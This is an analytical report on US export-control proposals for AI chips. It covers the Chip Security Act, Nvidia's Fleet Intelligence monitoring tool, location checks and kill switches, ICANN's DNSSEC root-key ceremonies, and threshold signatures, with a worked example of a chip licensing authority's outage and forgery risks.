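Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. The National Security Agency had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authorization decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. With every encrypted call, the chip sent a short block of data that identified the key investigators needed. The receiving chip would decrypt the call only if a checksum in that block was correct.

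In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that this 16-bit checksum was too short. A random block would pass about once in 65,536 tries, so a caller could keep guessing until one worked, then make encrypted calls that investigators could not decrypt. Few people outside government bought the phones, and officials abandoned the scheme within a few years.

Nvidia describes Clipper as a central weakness that adversaries could have exploited. That was a reasonable fear, but nobody is known to have stolen the two halves of the keys. The flaw Blaze found helped users escape government control, which is closer to running a chip on forged licenses than to locking someone else out of theirs. Clipper is better evidence for Nvidia's other claim, that customers avoid a product if they know a government holds a key to it.

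*The Chip Security Act*, from the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, rejects the comparison with Clipper. It argues that location checks would need no new hardware and could not read a customer's data, and that companies would run them openly, whereas Clipper used a secret algorithm. These are good arguments for location checks, but they are weaker for a licensing scheme, which would again give a government agency a key that controls a product in private hands.

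### The March 2026 rewrite

The Chip Security Act had changed a great deal by the time it reached a vote. The U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*, dated July 15, 2025, already counted on-site audits as a chip security mechanism, so an exporter might comply without putting anything in the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, gives the vote as 42 to 0.

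Rehman (2026) writes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text would give Commerce a year to require the mechanisms, instead of the original 180 days. The follow-up study would be due after two years instead of one, and Commerce could ignore its results because the committee changed "shall" to "may". Rehman, who wants faster enforcement and says she has no legal background, blames the changes on pressure from the chip industry. She also objects that the audits are only "periodic", since a smuggler who knows the date can move the evidence.

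In June 2026 Huizenga offered a similar text as an addition to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) keeps the original definition of a chip security mechanism but adds a list of examples:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic attestations, usually by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, that all of them are accounted for;
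- "ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server";
- other mechanisms that Commerce decides can show, "with significant confidence", that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

Commerce would have to require a mechanism that can reliably detect diversion, but the mechanism would not have to run on the chip. If a check failed, the chip would keep running, and the exporter might have to tell Commerce after a reasonable time to investigate or repair the fault.

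The amendment also contains a rule of construction, a clause on how officials and courts should read a law. Under this clause, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require mechanisms that hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". FDD Action (2026), another group that supports the bill, had listed a rule of construction among the bill's provisions in early March.

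The clause means only that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require a kill switch. It does not stop Commerce from requiring one or Nvidia from adding one voluntarily, so the CAIS Action Fund overstates its effect in claiming that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. Another clause in the same list preserves Commerce's powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A future secretary might try to use that law to make an off-switch a condition of exporting, and the new bill would not clearly prevent this.

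The rest of the rewrite would make such an attempt harder to defend. The original bill told Commerce to look for ways to "prevent, hinder, and detect" unauthorized use. The equivalent goal in the June text is only to detect illegal diversion, and the phrase about modifying a chip's functionality is gone. A court would probably see that Congress had deliberately moved away from disablement. However, the drafters kept a general instruction to study "any other method" of preventing unauthorized use, and they did not explicitly forbid kill switches, though they could have done so in one sentence.

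The June text also excludes GPUs not designed or marketed for data centers, so it would not cover the CT scanners in Nvidia's argument. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 concerns AI models, not chips.

### Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products so that exporters can show they are following US rules (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia had introduced the tool in 2025 and said it already monitored more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

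Fleet Intelligence was originally a product for customers who wanted to monitor their own machines. It shows them where their GPUs are, tracks the health of the systems, and uses cryptography to check that nobody has altered them. Nvidia offers it free and publishes its code as open source. The company has described it as read-only, meaning that it collects data but cannot change how a GPU works. If so, it can report a chip's location but cannot block or disable the chip.

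In 2025 Nvidia distinguished acceptable remote features from backdoors partly by saying that the acceptable ones were optional. Under the new requirement, a neocloud in Malaysia that wants Nvidia's chips will no longer be able to decline the tool, though it will still know the tool is there and can inspect the published code.

Owners can remove software that they install. If a smuggler wiped the server, the GPU would disappear from Nvidia's records, and Nvidia would know that a chip was missing but not where it had gone. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are still there. Supporters of licensing want more than location reports because a license requirement would not depend on anyone noticing that a chip was missing.

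### What Nvidia could already do

Because Nvidia signs its chips' firmware, it could release a version that required a license, shut the chip down on command or disabled it outright. This is Nvidia's strongest power over its chips, and it predates all of these proposals.

However, owners could refuse to install that release, so the signing key alone is not a kill switch. Nvidia's denial can therefore be true even though Nvidia could build one. But refusing every update would leave owners without security fixes, and they would have to trust Nvidia each time they accepted one.

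The denial is also hard for outsiders to check because Nvidia does not publish the source code of its GPU firmware. Nvidia could let an independent laboratory read the code, build the firmware and compare it with the firmware on customers' chips. If they matched, the laboratory could be fairly confident that the firmware had no kill switch, but it would have to examine the silicon separately. Nvidia would need to repeat the firmware check for each new release. China's regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents, which could not settle the question for long.

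The table compares the bill with Nvidia's existing powers.

| Power | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Text offered for the defense bill, June 2026 | Nvidia in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a chip's location | Required on every exported advanced AI chip | Permitted as one way to detect diversion; audits or attestations could replace it | Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for neoclouds outside the US |
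| Refusing to run without a license | Not required, but the follow-up study could have led to it | Neither required nor clearly forbidden | No such check known |
| Disabling on command | Not required, but the follow-up study could have led to it | Neither required nor clearly forbidden | Nvidia denies having this power, but could sign firmware that added it |

### Could a location check stop a chip?

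Nvidia argues that kill switches create single points of failure, and supporters of the bill reply that a location check is not a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund says that a chip with ping-based location verification would keep working even after someone moved it to another country. Whether that is right depends on how the check works and how it can fail.

In a typical location check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server measures how long the reply took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that returns within one millisecond came from within about 100 kilometers. The CAIS Action Fund gives the precision as about 50 miles, or 80 kilometers, which would require a reply within 0.8 milliseconds. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply,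 but could make it seem closer only by extracting the chip's key and answering from another machine near the server.

The supporters are right about lockout. If the server went offline, the chips would keep computing, but nobody could learn where they were until it came back. An intruder who controlled the server could hide smuggled chips or raise false alarms about honest owners. A false alarm might lead Nvidia or Commerce to investigate an innocent company and delay its next delivery, but people would make those decisions over days or weeks, with time to find the error, and the chips the company already had would be unaffected. A stolen license-signing key or a failed licensing server would do far more harm.

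Their reply is a less complete answer to the claim that location checks add new vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike's Falcon was not a kill switch either, yet one bad file crashed millions of computers. Location-checking software on hundreds of thousands of GPUs could fail similarly if it had deep system access and every copy updated at once. Running the software where a crash could not bring down the GPU would reduce the danger. The CAIS Action Fund argues that the check would only extend the remote attestation that modern GPUs already perform. That would keep the addition small, but it would still need updates.

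The bill would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported chip, including its location and current user. A spy who stole a copy would have a map of much of the world's AI computing outside the United States, though the theft would not disable any chips.

Location checks could later contribute to a lockout if a licensing authority refused licenses to any chip that could not prove where it was. A broken location server would then stop chips as surely as a broken licensing server, once their reserve licenses ran out. The June 2026 text would not set up such an authority. But moving from reporting locations to refusing licenses would be much easier once every exported chip already answered location checks, and foreign buyers have reason to consider what a later Congress might do.

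Nvidia calls hard-coded, single-point controls "always a bad idea", but a chip that runs only Nvidia-signed firmware has such a control, and Nvidia holds the key. Nvidia could fairly answer that this control protects the owner from corrupted firmware like that installed at the Polish wind and solar farms. A license requirement would create the same kind of concentrated risk in order to restrain the owner. Its supporters therefore have to show that the restraint justifies a risk that the owner did not choose and gains little from.

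### Into the defense bill

The House passed its version of the defense bill on July 22, 2026, by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November 11 the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Support grew that month as lawmakers questioned Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company under investigation on suspicion of smuggling chips to China.

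On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to put the act in the final defense package. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, and her sources said the act had changed little. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass the package, but the act had a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

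Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that audits remained an alternative to checks on the chip. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, had said the bill would require chipmakers to track their chips' location, which is stricter than the June text. Neither source mentions the kill switch clause, so its final wording was still uncertain in early December.

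If the president signed the June text in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to require the basic mechanisms. The study of enhancements would be due a year later, and Commerce could require any it chose as late as December 2030. Given the development times from CNAS and Ansari, licensed chips could hardly be in wide use before 2032. The law would therefore be in force for several years before a government had to decide whether location checks were enough.

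### What Chinese buyers did

China's reaction is the best available evidence of how a rival state would treat a chip it suspected of having a foreign kill switch. After the summons, Chinese officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia said it sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, a tiny sum for the company.

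In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a more powerful chip. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, and the Standard reports that in August the company put its revenue from Chinese data centers near zero.

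Suspicion of backdoors probably explains only part of this. Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare gives it a convenient reason to tell them to. Lau and colleagues do not say why the approved H200s had not shipped, and American conditions may have been as much of an obstacle as Chinese ones. According to Eastland, Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October 2026, so distrust of the company did not end its sales there.

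Chinese AI companies have been less cautious than their government. Some rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, where the owner can cut off their access and may be subject to American rules. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted chip shipments to several of those countries because of these rentals. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. People who take such risks to get chips would probably accept a license requirement if they had no better choice and expected to keep receiving licenses.

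Chinese officials discouraged use of the H20 over an off-switch that nobody had shown to exist. When planning for a war or a trade dispute, they would be unlikely to let ministries, banks or power companies depend on chips that openly needed a new signature from Washington every eight days. That counts against Petrie's hope that licensing could make it acceptable to sell advanced chips to distrusted countries, at least for their most important systems. The H20 is a weak test of what companies would do, though, because it was a reduced-performance chip competing with improving Chinese ones. A licensed chip far ahead of anything made in China would be harder to turn down.

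The Chinese government might also be less hostile if it held one of the signing keys, because Washington could not then stop chips in China on its own. The Chip Security Act does not offer foreign governments a share in control. Its June 2026 text imposes no requirements on chips inside the United States, so Chinese and European owners would have to accept checks that American owners of the same chips would not face.

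## The internet's root key: custody shared among many holders

Sharing a license-signing key with rival states would be new, but since 2010 people from many countries have helped guard one of the internet's most important keys, the root key of the Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC). These extensions protect the directory that translates website names into network addresses. ICANN, the American nonprofit that coordinates the directory, keeps the key through an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers.

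The directory has levels. The root, at the top, lists the servers responsible for endings such as .com, and those servers list the ones responsible for names such as example.com. With DNSSEC, each level signs its entries, including one that identifies the public key of the level below, so every signature ultimately depends on the root key. Internet providers and companies run resolvers, computers that look up names for users. A resolver that checks signatures holds a copy of the root's public key.

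Browsers tolerate a missing revocation check, but a resolver that checks DNSSEC stops giving answers if the root's signatures are invalid or have expired, and its users can't reach websites by name. A remotely licensed chip similarly stops working without a valid license.

ICANN's root key signs only the short list of keys that may sign the root directory. Verisign, an American company, holds the issuing key that signs the directory itself, and each issuing key normally lasts three months.

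### Two vaults and fourteen officers

ICANN keeps the private key in hardware security modules at each of its two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, requires three of a site's seven "crypto officers" to take part whenever a module is used. The officers are volunteers who are not allowed to work for ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign.

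Each officer's smartcard stays in a safe deposit box at the site. A box opens only with two physical keys, one held by ICANN's staff and the other by the officer, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024). The smartcards all have the same PIN, which the policy prints, so the protection comes from the boxes, the safes and the witnesses.

About four times a year, three officers meet staff at one of the sites for a key ceremony. ICANN publishes a script beforehand and streams the event live. In a typical ceremony, they use the root key to sign the issuing keys for a later quarter. No signature may be valid for more than 21 days or expire more than 180 days after the ceremony, so each ceremony produces a series of short-lived signatures that take effect one after another.

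ICANN also keeps encrypted backups of the root key at both sites. It has divided the key that decrypts them among seven other volunteers, called recovery key share holders, any five of whom can reconstruct it. Each must prove once a year that they still have their share. Five holders acting without ICANN could not recover the root key, because they would not have a backup to decrypt.

The crypto officers can't always stop ICANN from signing, although according to early slides published by Registro.br, Brazil's domain name registry, it could not sign without three of the seven. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), staff may drill open the boxes, while filming, if the officers can't attend and the signatures are about to expire. If neither site is accessible, staff may make a temporary root key in another module.

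The officers therefore make it hard to use the key secretly, but they cannot stop ICANN from using it openly. ICANN's ability to sign without them protects users against a lockout caused by missing officers. The arrangement would not satisfy a state that wanted a real veto, because everything needed to sign is in two buildings in the United States, and a government that could compel ICANN's staff would not need the officers.

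### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before the fortieth ceremony, staff in El Segundo found they could not open one of the safes. Davies (2020) postponed the event in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* and noted that ICANN could move it to the replica site in Virginia. Repairs began on Friday morning. According to The Register (2020), a locksmith drilled out the lock. Davies (2020) reported on Saturday, in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, that the safe was open. The ceremony took place about three days late.

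Internet users noticed nothing because the previous ceremony had already signed the keys for the first quarter of the year. The delayed ceremony was for the quarter starting in April, so ICANN still had more than six weeks. A licensing authority whose chips' licenses expired in a few days could not have waited for a locksmith.

The pandemic then threatened the next ceremony, due in April in Virginia. In a contingency plan, ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if too few people could meet. Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, wrote that the worst case would come in July. ICANN moved the ceremony to California, where most of the staff live, and kept attendance to a minimum. Four officers sent in the keys to their boxes and staff acted on their behalf, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root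 zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020).

That ceremony signed keys for three quarters instead of one, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* records, and ICANN did not need another until February 2021. The extra signatures would have broken the 180-day limit if ICANN had released them at once. The policy lets ICANN store them securely and hand them to Verisign only as they come within the limit, if executives at both organizations agree.

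A licensing authority could protect chips in the same way. It could sign months of licenses in advance and deposit them with an independent body, which would release one a week. Owners would not hold a large reserve, and a fire at the signing center would not stop their chips. But the depository would need more protection than ICANN's. A root signature is useless before its start date, but licenses in Petrie's 2024 design carry no date, so an owner who stole them could use them even after the authority had decided to stop the chip. The main 2025 design uses random nonces, so its licenses could not be signed in advance.

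### Changing the root key

Changing the root key is riskier than holding a ceremony, because every resolver that checks signatures has to accept the new public key before ICANN starts signing with it. Many resolvers do this automatically, accepting a new key after it has appeared in the root directory with the old key's signature for 30 days. If a thief used a stolen root key to introduce a key of their own, ICANN would have a month to notice and revoke the stolen key.

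ICANN planned to change the root key for the first time in October 2017, but postponed the change for a year after measurements taken shortly beforehand suggested that a significant number of resolvers still had only the old key (Wessels and Arends, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*). In September 2018 the board voted to go ahead, although it expected temporary problems for perhaps a couple of million people. Murphy (2018) reports in *KSK vote was NOT unanimous* that one director voted against it, partly because no outside experts had published a peer-reviewed study of the risks.

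The change caused little trouble. CircleID's *Recognizing Lessons Learned From the First DNSSEC Key Rollover* (2019) credits outreach and measurement by ICANN, Verisign and others with avoiding disruption for billions of users. Smaller failures may still have occurred, and the article describes work in which Verisign staff took part.

Under its policy, ICANN expects to use a root key for about five years, but the one it adopted in October 2018 stayed in service for eight before the second change. ICANN attributed the delay to the pandemic and to an upgrade of its security modules. It had already generated a replacement in 2023, but the new modules required another key, which it made in 2024. A licensing authority that bought modules from a single supplier could face a similar forced change, and chips with the public key fixed in silicon could not switch to the new key.

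ICANN published the new key on January 11, 2025, and began signing with it on October 11, 2026. In those 21 months it urged operators, especially those who had entered the old key by hand, to check their systems. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they trust had the new one. That figure leaves out resolvers that do not report, which may include the oldest and worst maintained.

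Four days after the switch to the new key, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain name registry, JPRS. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027 and begin deleting copies of it that April.

A chip could learn a new public key in the same way, without new firmware. The new key would arrive inside licenses signed with the old one, and the chip would trust it only after using up several of them. With the allowance in Petrie's 2024 example, using up four licenses would take about 31 days of continuous work, which is close to the resolvers' waiting period, and the chip would not need a clock to enforce the delay. It would need protected memory for a hash of the new key, since its spare fuses could not hold one.

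ICANN also has a plan for losing the key altogether. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025), staff would discover the loss at the next ceremony at the latest, when Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures. They would have 48 hours to publish a replacement, and operators would then get at least 30 days' notice. Those two periods total 32 days, one day less than the 33 days of signatures.

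Theft of the key would be easier to recover from than loss if ICANN still had a copy. An automatic revocation must be signed with the key it revokes. Without the private key, ICANN could not revoke the key this way, and every operator would have to install the replacement by hand.

### How to split a key

ICANN divides its recovery key by secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose any two of several people should be able to recover the number 7, but no one should be able to do so alone. A dealer chooses a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Person 1 gets the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 10. Person 2 gets 13 and person 3 gets 16.

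Two points determine a line, so persons 1 and 3 can combine their shares as 3/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 16 and get 7. One point is of no use, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require *k* people instead of two, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, which *k* points determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so fewer than *k* shares give no information about the secret.

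Secret sharing protects a key only while it is stored. To use the key, the holders have to combine their shares in one device, and whoever controls that device could copy the key. ICANN reduces this risk by combining the shares inside a security module, and it should almost never need to combine them at all. An authority that issued licenses daily would have to reconstruct its key every day.

A threshold signature avoids this. The holders sign with their shares and never assemble the key. FROST, the best-known method, works with a family of signatures invented by Claus Schnorr, in which the signer calculates

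*z* = *r* + *c* × *s*

where *s* is the private key, *r* is a fresh random number and *c* is a hash that depends on the message. The signature consists of *z* and a value derived from *r*. Because the formula only multiplies *s* by a number and adds to it, each holder can do the calculation on a share. If the shares of persons 1 and 3 combine with weights of 3/2 and −1/2, each multiplies their own share by its weight and by *c*, then adds a random number of their own. The two results add up to a valid *z*.

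RFC 9591, which the Internet Research Task Force published in 2024, specifies FROST in two rounds:

1. Each participating holder picks two secret random numbers and sends out commitments to them, which reveal nothing about the numbers but prevent the holder from changing them later.
2. Each holder receives the message and everyone's commitments, calculates a partial signature and returns it. A coordinator adds the partial signatures together.

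Each holder mixes its two random numbers in a proportion that depends on the message and the whole list of commitments. This prevents an attacker from combining the results of many simultaneous signing sessions into a signature that nobody approved.

The finished signature looks identical to one made by a single signer. A chip would need only one public key, and its checking circuit would not have to change if it already supported a suitable scheme, such as the widely used Ed25519. But nobody can tell from the signature which holders took part. States that wanted to know who had approved a license would need separate records, or chips that checked several ordinary signatures instead of one.

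The way the holders create the key determines whether it is ever in one place. The method in the RFC's appendix uses a trusted dealer, who knows the whole key and is supposed to delete it after handing out the shares. Rival states would probably insist on generating the shares together so that nobody ever sees the whole key. FROST can use shares made this way, but the RFC does not specify how to make them.

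Holders can also replace their shares without changing the public key. In Petrie's 2025 design, where the chips' public key is fixed, this would let the authority retire a holder or respond to the theft of one share. The old shares do not expire, however, so *k* former holders who kept theirs could still sign licenses together. Everyone else would have to trust enough of them to destroy their shares.

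Officers can't meet for every license, so the holders of an issuing key would keep their shares on machines that signed automatically. Automatic signing would bring back the weakness that DigiNotar's intruder exploited. If seven machines in seven countries signed whatever the coordinator sent them, an intruder at the coordinator could obtain any license without stealing a share. To prevent this, each holder's machine would have to check every request against its own list of chips and allowances.

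### Forging and blocking

When a key is shared among *n* holders and *k* of them must sign, raising *k* makes theft harder and lockout easier. An attacker needs the shares of *k* holders to forge licenses, but can block licenses by stopping *n* − *k* + 1 holders from signing, since fewer than *k* are then willing and able to sign. The two numbers add up to *n* + 1.

With seven holders, the number needed to forge a signature and the number needed to block one always add up to eight. If five must sign, forging takes five and blocking takes three. If four must sign, forging and blocking each take four. Petrie's suggestion of requiring two-thirds of a group of regulators would mean five out of seven. Under the proposal to accept a signature from any one of several states (*k* = 1), forging takes one state and blocking takes all of them. If all must sign, as in Aarne and Petrie's basic version,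 forging takes all of them and blocking takes one.

The probabilities depend on how often holders fail. Suppose that each of seven holders has a 5% chance over some period of losing its share to a thief, and also a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign, and that the holders fail independently. The chance that at least *m* of them fail in one of these ways is the sum, for each *j* from *m* to 7, of

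C(7, *j*) × 0.05<sup>*j*</sup> × 0.95<sup>7 − *j*</sup>

where C(7, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* holders from seven. With *k* = 5, the chance of forgery is the chance that five or more fail, about 6 in a million, while the chance of a blockage is the chance that three or more fail, about 0.4%. With *k* = 4, both are about 0.02%.

Moving from four signers to five therefore makes forgery about 32 times less likely and blockage about 19 times more likely. An authority should choose based on which outcome it fears more and whether stolen shares or unavailable holders are more common. If each holder had a 1% chance of having its share stolen and a 10% chance of being unavailable, requiring four signers would give a forgery risk of less than one in a million but a blockage risk of about 0.27%. Requiring three would cut the blockage risk to about 0.02% and raise the forgery risk to only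 34 in a million.

That may be why ICANN needs only three of seven officers for a ceremony but five of seven share holders to recover the encryption key. A ceremony needs to go ahead even if some officers miss their flights, whereas recovery can wait. The backup is also far more dangerous in the wrong hands because a thief could take it away.

Adding holders is the only way to reduce both risks at once. With 13 holders and a threshold of seven, forging and blocking each require seven holders. This works only if the additional holders fail independently of the others.

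### Holders that act together

Holders would not fail independently if they belonged to allied governments, obeyed the same sanctions law or used the same model of security module. Suppose the seven holders form blocs of three, two and two, and each bloc has a 5% chance of failing as a unit, by handing over or withdrawing all its shares.

With *k* = 4, no bloc can forge or block alone, but any two can do either, since even the two small blocs together hold four shares. The chance that at least two of three blocs fail is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.73%, which is 37 times the figure for independent holders.

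With *k* = 5, the large bloc can block all licenses alone, because the other two hold only four shares between them. The chance of a blockage, either because the large bloc fails or because both small ones do, is about 5.2%. Forging a license requires the large bloc and one of the others, and the chance of this is about 0.49%, roughly 800 times the earlier figure.

| Signers needed (*k*) | Forging, independent holders | Blocking, independent holders | Forging, blocs of 3, 2 and 2 | Blocking, blocs of 3, 2 and 2 |
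|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.0006% | 5.2% | 0.49% |
| 4 | 0.019% | 0.019% | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 0.38% | 0.49% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 0.00001% | 4.4% | 0.013% | 14% |

If seven holders form three blocs and four holders must sign, the system behaves exactly like one with three holders of whom two must sign. Adding an eighth or ninth member to an existing bloc would make the group look more diverse without making it safer.

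A 5% failure rate also describes a state's behavior poorly. Thefts and fires happen more or less at random, but a government chooses whether to sign, and it would be most likely to refuse during a crisis, when its rivals most needed their chips.

### Rival states as holders

ICANN's experience is somewhat encouraging. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 14 current officers under 13 countries, including Chile and Zimbabwe, and no country has two officers at the same site. Jiankang Yao of China has held a recovery share since 2010. Dmitry Burkov of Russia was an officer in California from 2010 to 2023 and stayed in the role after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

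But these volunteers are technical experts who applied for the role, not representatives of their governments, and they have little to disagree about. Everyone who uses the internet wants the root directory to carry valid signatures, and an officer only has to confirm that a ceremony follows its script. AI chip licenses, however, control who may use scarce computing power, so Chinese and American holders could each gain by refusing to license the other country's data centers.

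If two blocs hold all the shares, either at least one bloc can sign alone or each can block the other. With seven shares split four and three and a threshold of four, the larger bloc could license its own chips and refuse its rival's. With a threshold of five, neither could get a license without the other's consent. A bloc is safe from the other's refusal only if it has enough shares to sign by itself, so no threshold can protect both blocs from lockout and also stop them from licensing whatever they like.

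Neutral holders help, but a single neutral holder would have too much influence. If the United States and China each held three of seven shares, a neutral country held the last one and four shares were needed to sign, any two of the three countries could issue or block licenses. The neutral country would have as much voting power as either rival with a third as many shares, and would be the obvious target for bribery, hacking or sanctions. If each rival held three shares, three neutral countries held one each and five shares were needed, a rival acting without the other would need two neutral countries to issue or block a license. The two rivals together could still do either without the neutral countries.

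Even then, two blocs that agreed could lock out the third, so a government considering a share would have to judge how alliances might change over a chip's working life. With blocs of three, two and two and a threshold of four, the two small blocs could control the system by allying. The agreement could require renegotiating the shares after such a change, but the new allies would have little reason to agree.

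Separate thresholds for different decisions could ease the problem. Four of seven holders might have to approve a chip's first license, while any two could renew it for a limited time. A hostile bloc could then keep an existing data center running only through short renewals, and shutting it down would take six holders' refusals. But thieves with two holders' keys, or two dishonest governments, could also keep a forbidden chip running until the limit. Each decision still involves a trade-off between forging and blocking, but the authority can choose a different balance for each.

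Rival states would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest a device with two security processors, one designed and made by each bloc, which would lock down if their outputs differed. A hidden backdoor in one would then be useless unless the other had the same one, and other countries could trust the device as long as the two blocs did not collude. The second processor would add to the cost, but they hope the security parts would be cheap enough relative to the chip that even a rise from, say, 5% to 10% would be acceptable. As in a two-of-two key scheme, both processors would have to agree, so a fault in either, accidental or deliberate, would stop the chip.

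Aarne and Petrie also consider having each bloc build the tamper-proof casing for the other's chips, since each would want a casing that its rival could not open. They reject the same idea for the processor that checks licenses, because a deliberate flaw in the license mechanism might let the bloc that designed it restrict the other's chips.

The software that makes the partial signatures raises a similar concern. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. If the random numbers of a holder using FROST were predictable, anyone who knew them could work out the holder's share from a partial signature. RFC 9591 reduces this danger by mixing the secret share into the process that generates the random numbers. Because the specification is public, each state could write its own signing software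 instead of running a rival's.

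## One million licensed chips: a worked example

ICANN's officers need to meet only four times a year because the root key signs only a short list of other keys. A licensing authority's everyday key would sign much more. This example uses a hypothetical authority that licenses a million chips and could face four problems: a thief copies an issuing key, the servers go down, a government orders it to cut off one country, or a fire destroys its root key. Except where a source is named, the authority's rules and numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

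### How many licenses it would sign

Petrie's 2025 paper assumes a million chips with 1,000 security blocks each, and two licenses a day for each block. The authority would have to sign two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second. Checking each license for one minute would take more than four million people working eight-hour shifts, so machines would have to do it. Because a restarted chip needs its licenses immediately, the issuing key would have to be online at all hours.

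The authority could reduce the number of signatures by arranging a chip's 1,000 nonces in a Merkle tree, as a transparency log does with its entries, and signing only the root hash. It would then make 23 signatures a second, but each block would need a circuit to compute the ten hashes that verify its nonce's place in the tree. People still could not judge the requests, because they cannot learn anything about a chip from its random nonces. They could decide how many chips each owner may license and have the servers apply those limits.

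Petrie's 2024 design needs far fewer signatures because one license covers a whole chip. With an allowance of 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, a chip running continuously would need a new license about once a month, and the authority would sign about 33,000 a day. Seventy clerks could check that many by hand, though they would only be comparing device IDs with a list. Because the license IDs are predictable, the authority could keep its issuing key offline and sign a month's licenses in one batch. It would probably still want an online key, since new customers and owners who had lost their licenses could not wait a month.

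The example authority uses the 2024 design, because only licenses with predictable IDs can be stored, and adds a root key:

- Each license lasts 30 days, and an owner collects the next one when a chip has 14 days left.
- The chips belong to ten batches of 100,000, each with its own online issuing key.
- The chips' firmware contains the public half of an offline root key, which certifies the issuing keys.
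- Each certificate covers three license IDs, or 90 days of running. Officers meet every quarter to certify the keys for the following quarter, so the authority always has certified keys for at least 90 more days.

### The same delay for outages and halts

Suppose the authority issues no licenses for *t* days. Let *L* be the number of days a license lasts and *R* the reserve, meaning the number of days a chip has left when its owner renews. If renewals are spread evenly over time, the chips have between *R* and *R* + *L* days left when issuing stops. The share that has gone dark after *t* days is

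(*t* − *R*) / *L*

with a negative result counting as 0 and anything above 1 counting as 1. If *L* is 30 and there is no reserve, a nine-day outage darkens 30% of the chips, or 300,000. With a reserve of 14 days, it darkens none.

The formula is the same whether issuing stopped because a server burned out or because the authority refused to issue licenses, since chips receive no license in either case. If the example authority decided to stop every chip, the reserve that keeps chips running through a two-week outage would also keep them all running for the first 14 days. About 33,000 chips would then stop each day, and the last would stop on day 44.

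| License length (*L*) | Reserve (*R*) | Dark after 9 days | Dark after 20 days | Last chip stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | None | 100% | 100% | After 12 hours |
| 30 days | None | 30% | 67% | Day 30 |
| 30 days | 14 days | 0% | 20% | Day 44 |
| 1 day | 14 days | 0% | 100% | Day 15 |
| 1 day | 43 days | 0% | 0% | Day 44 |

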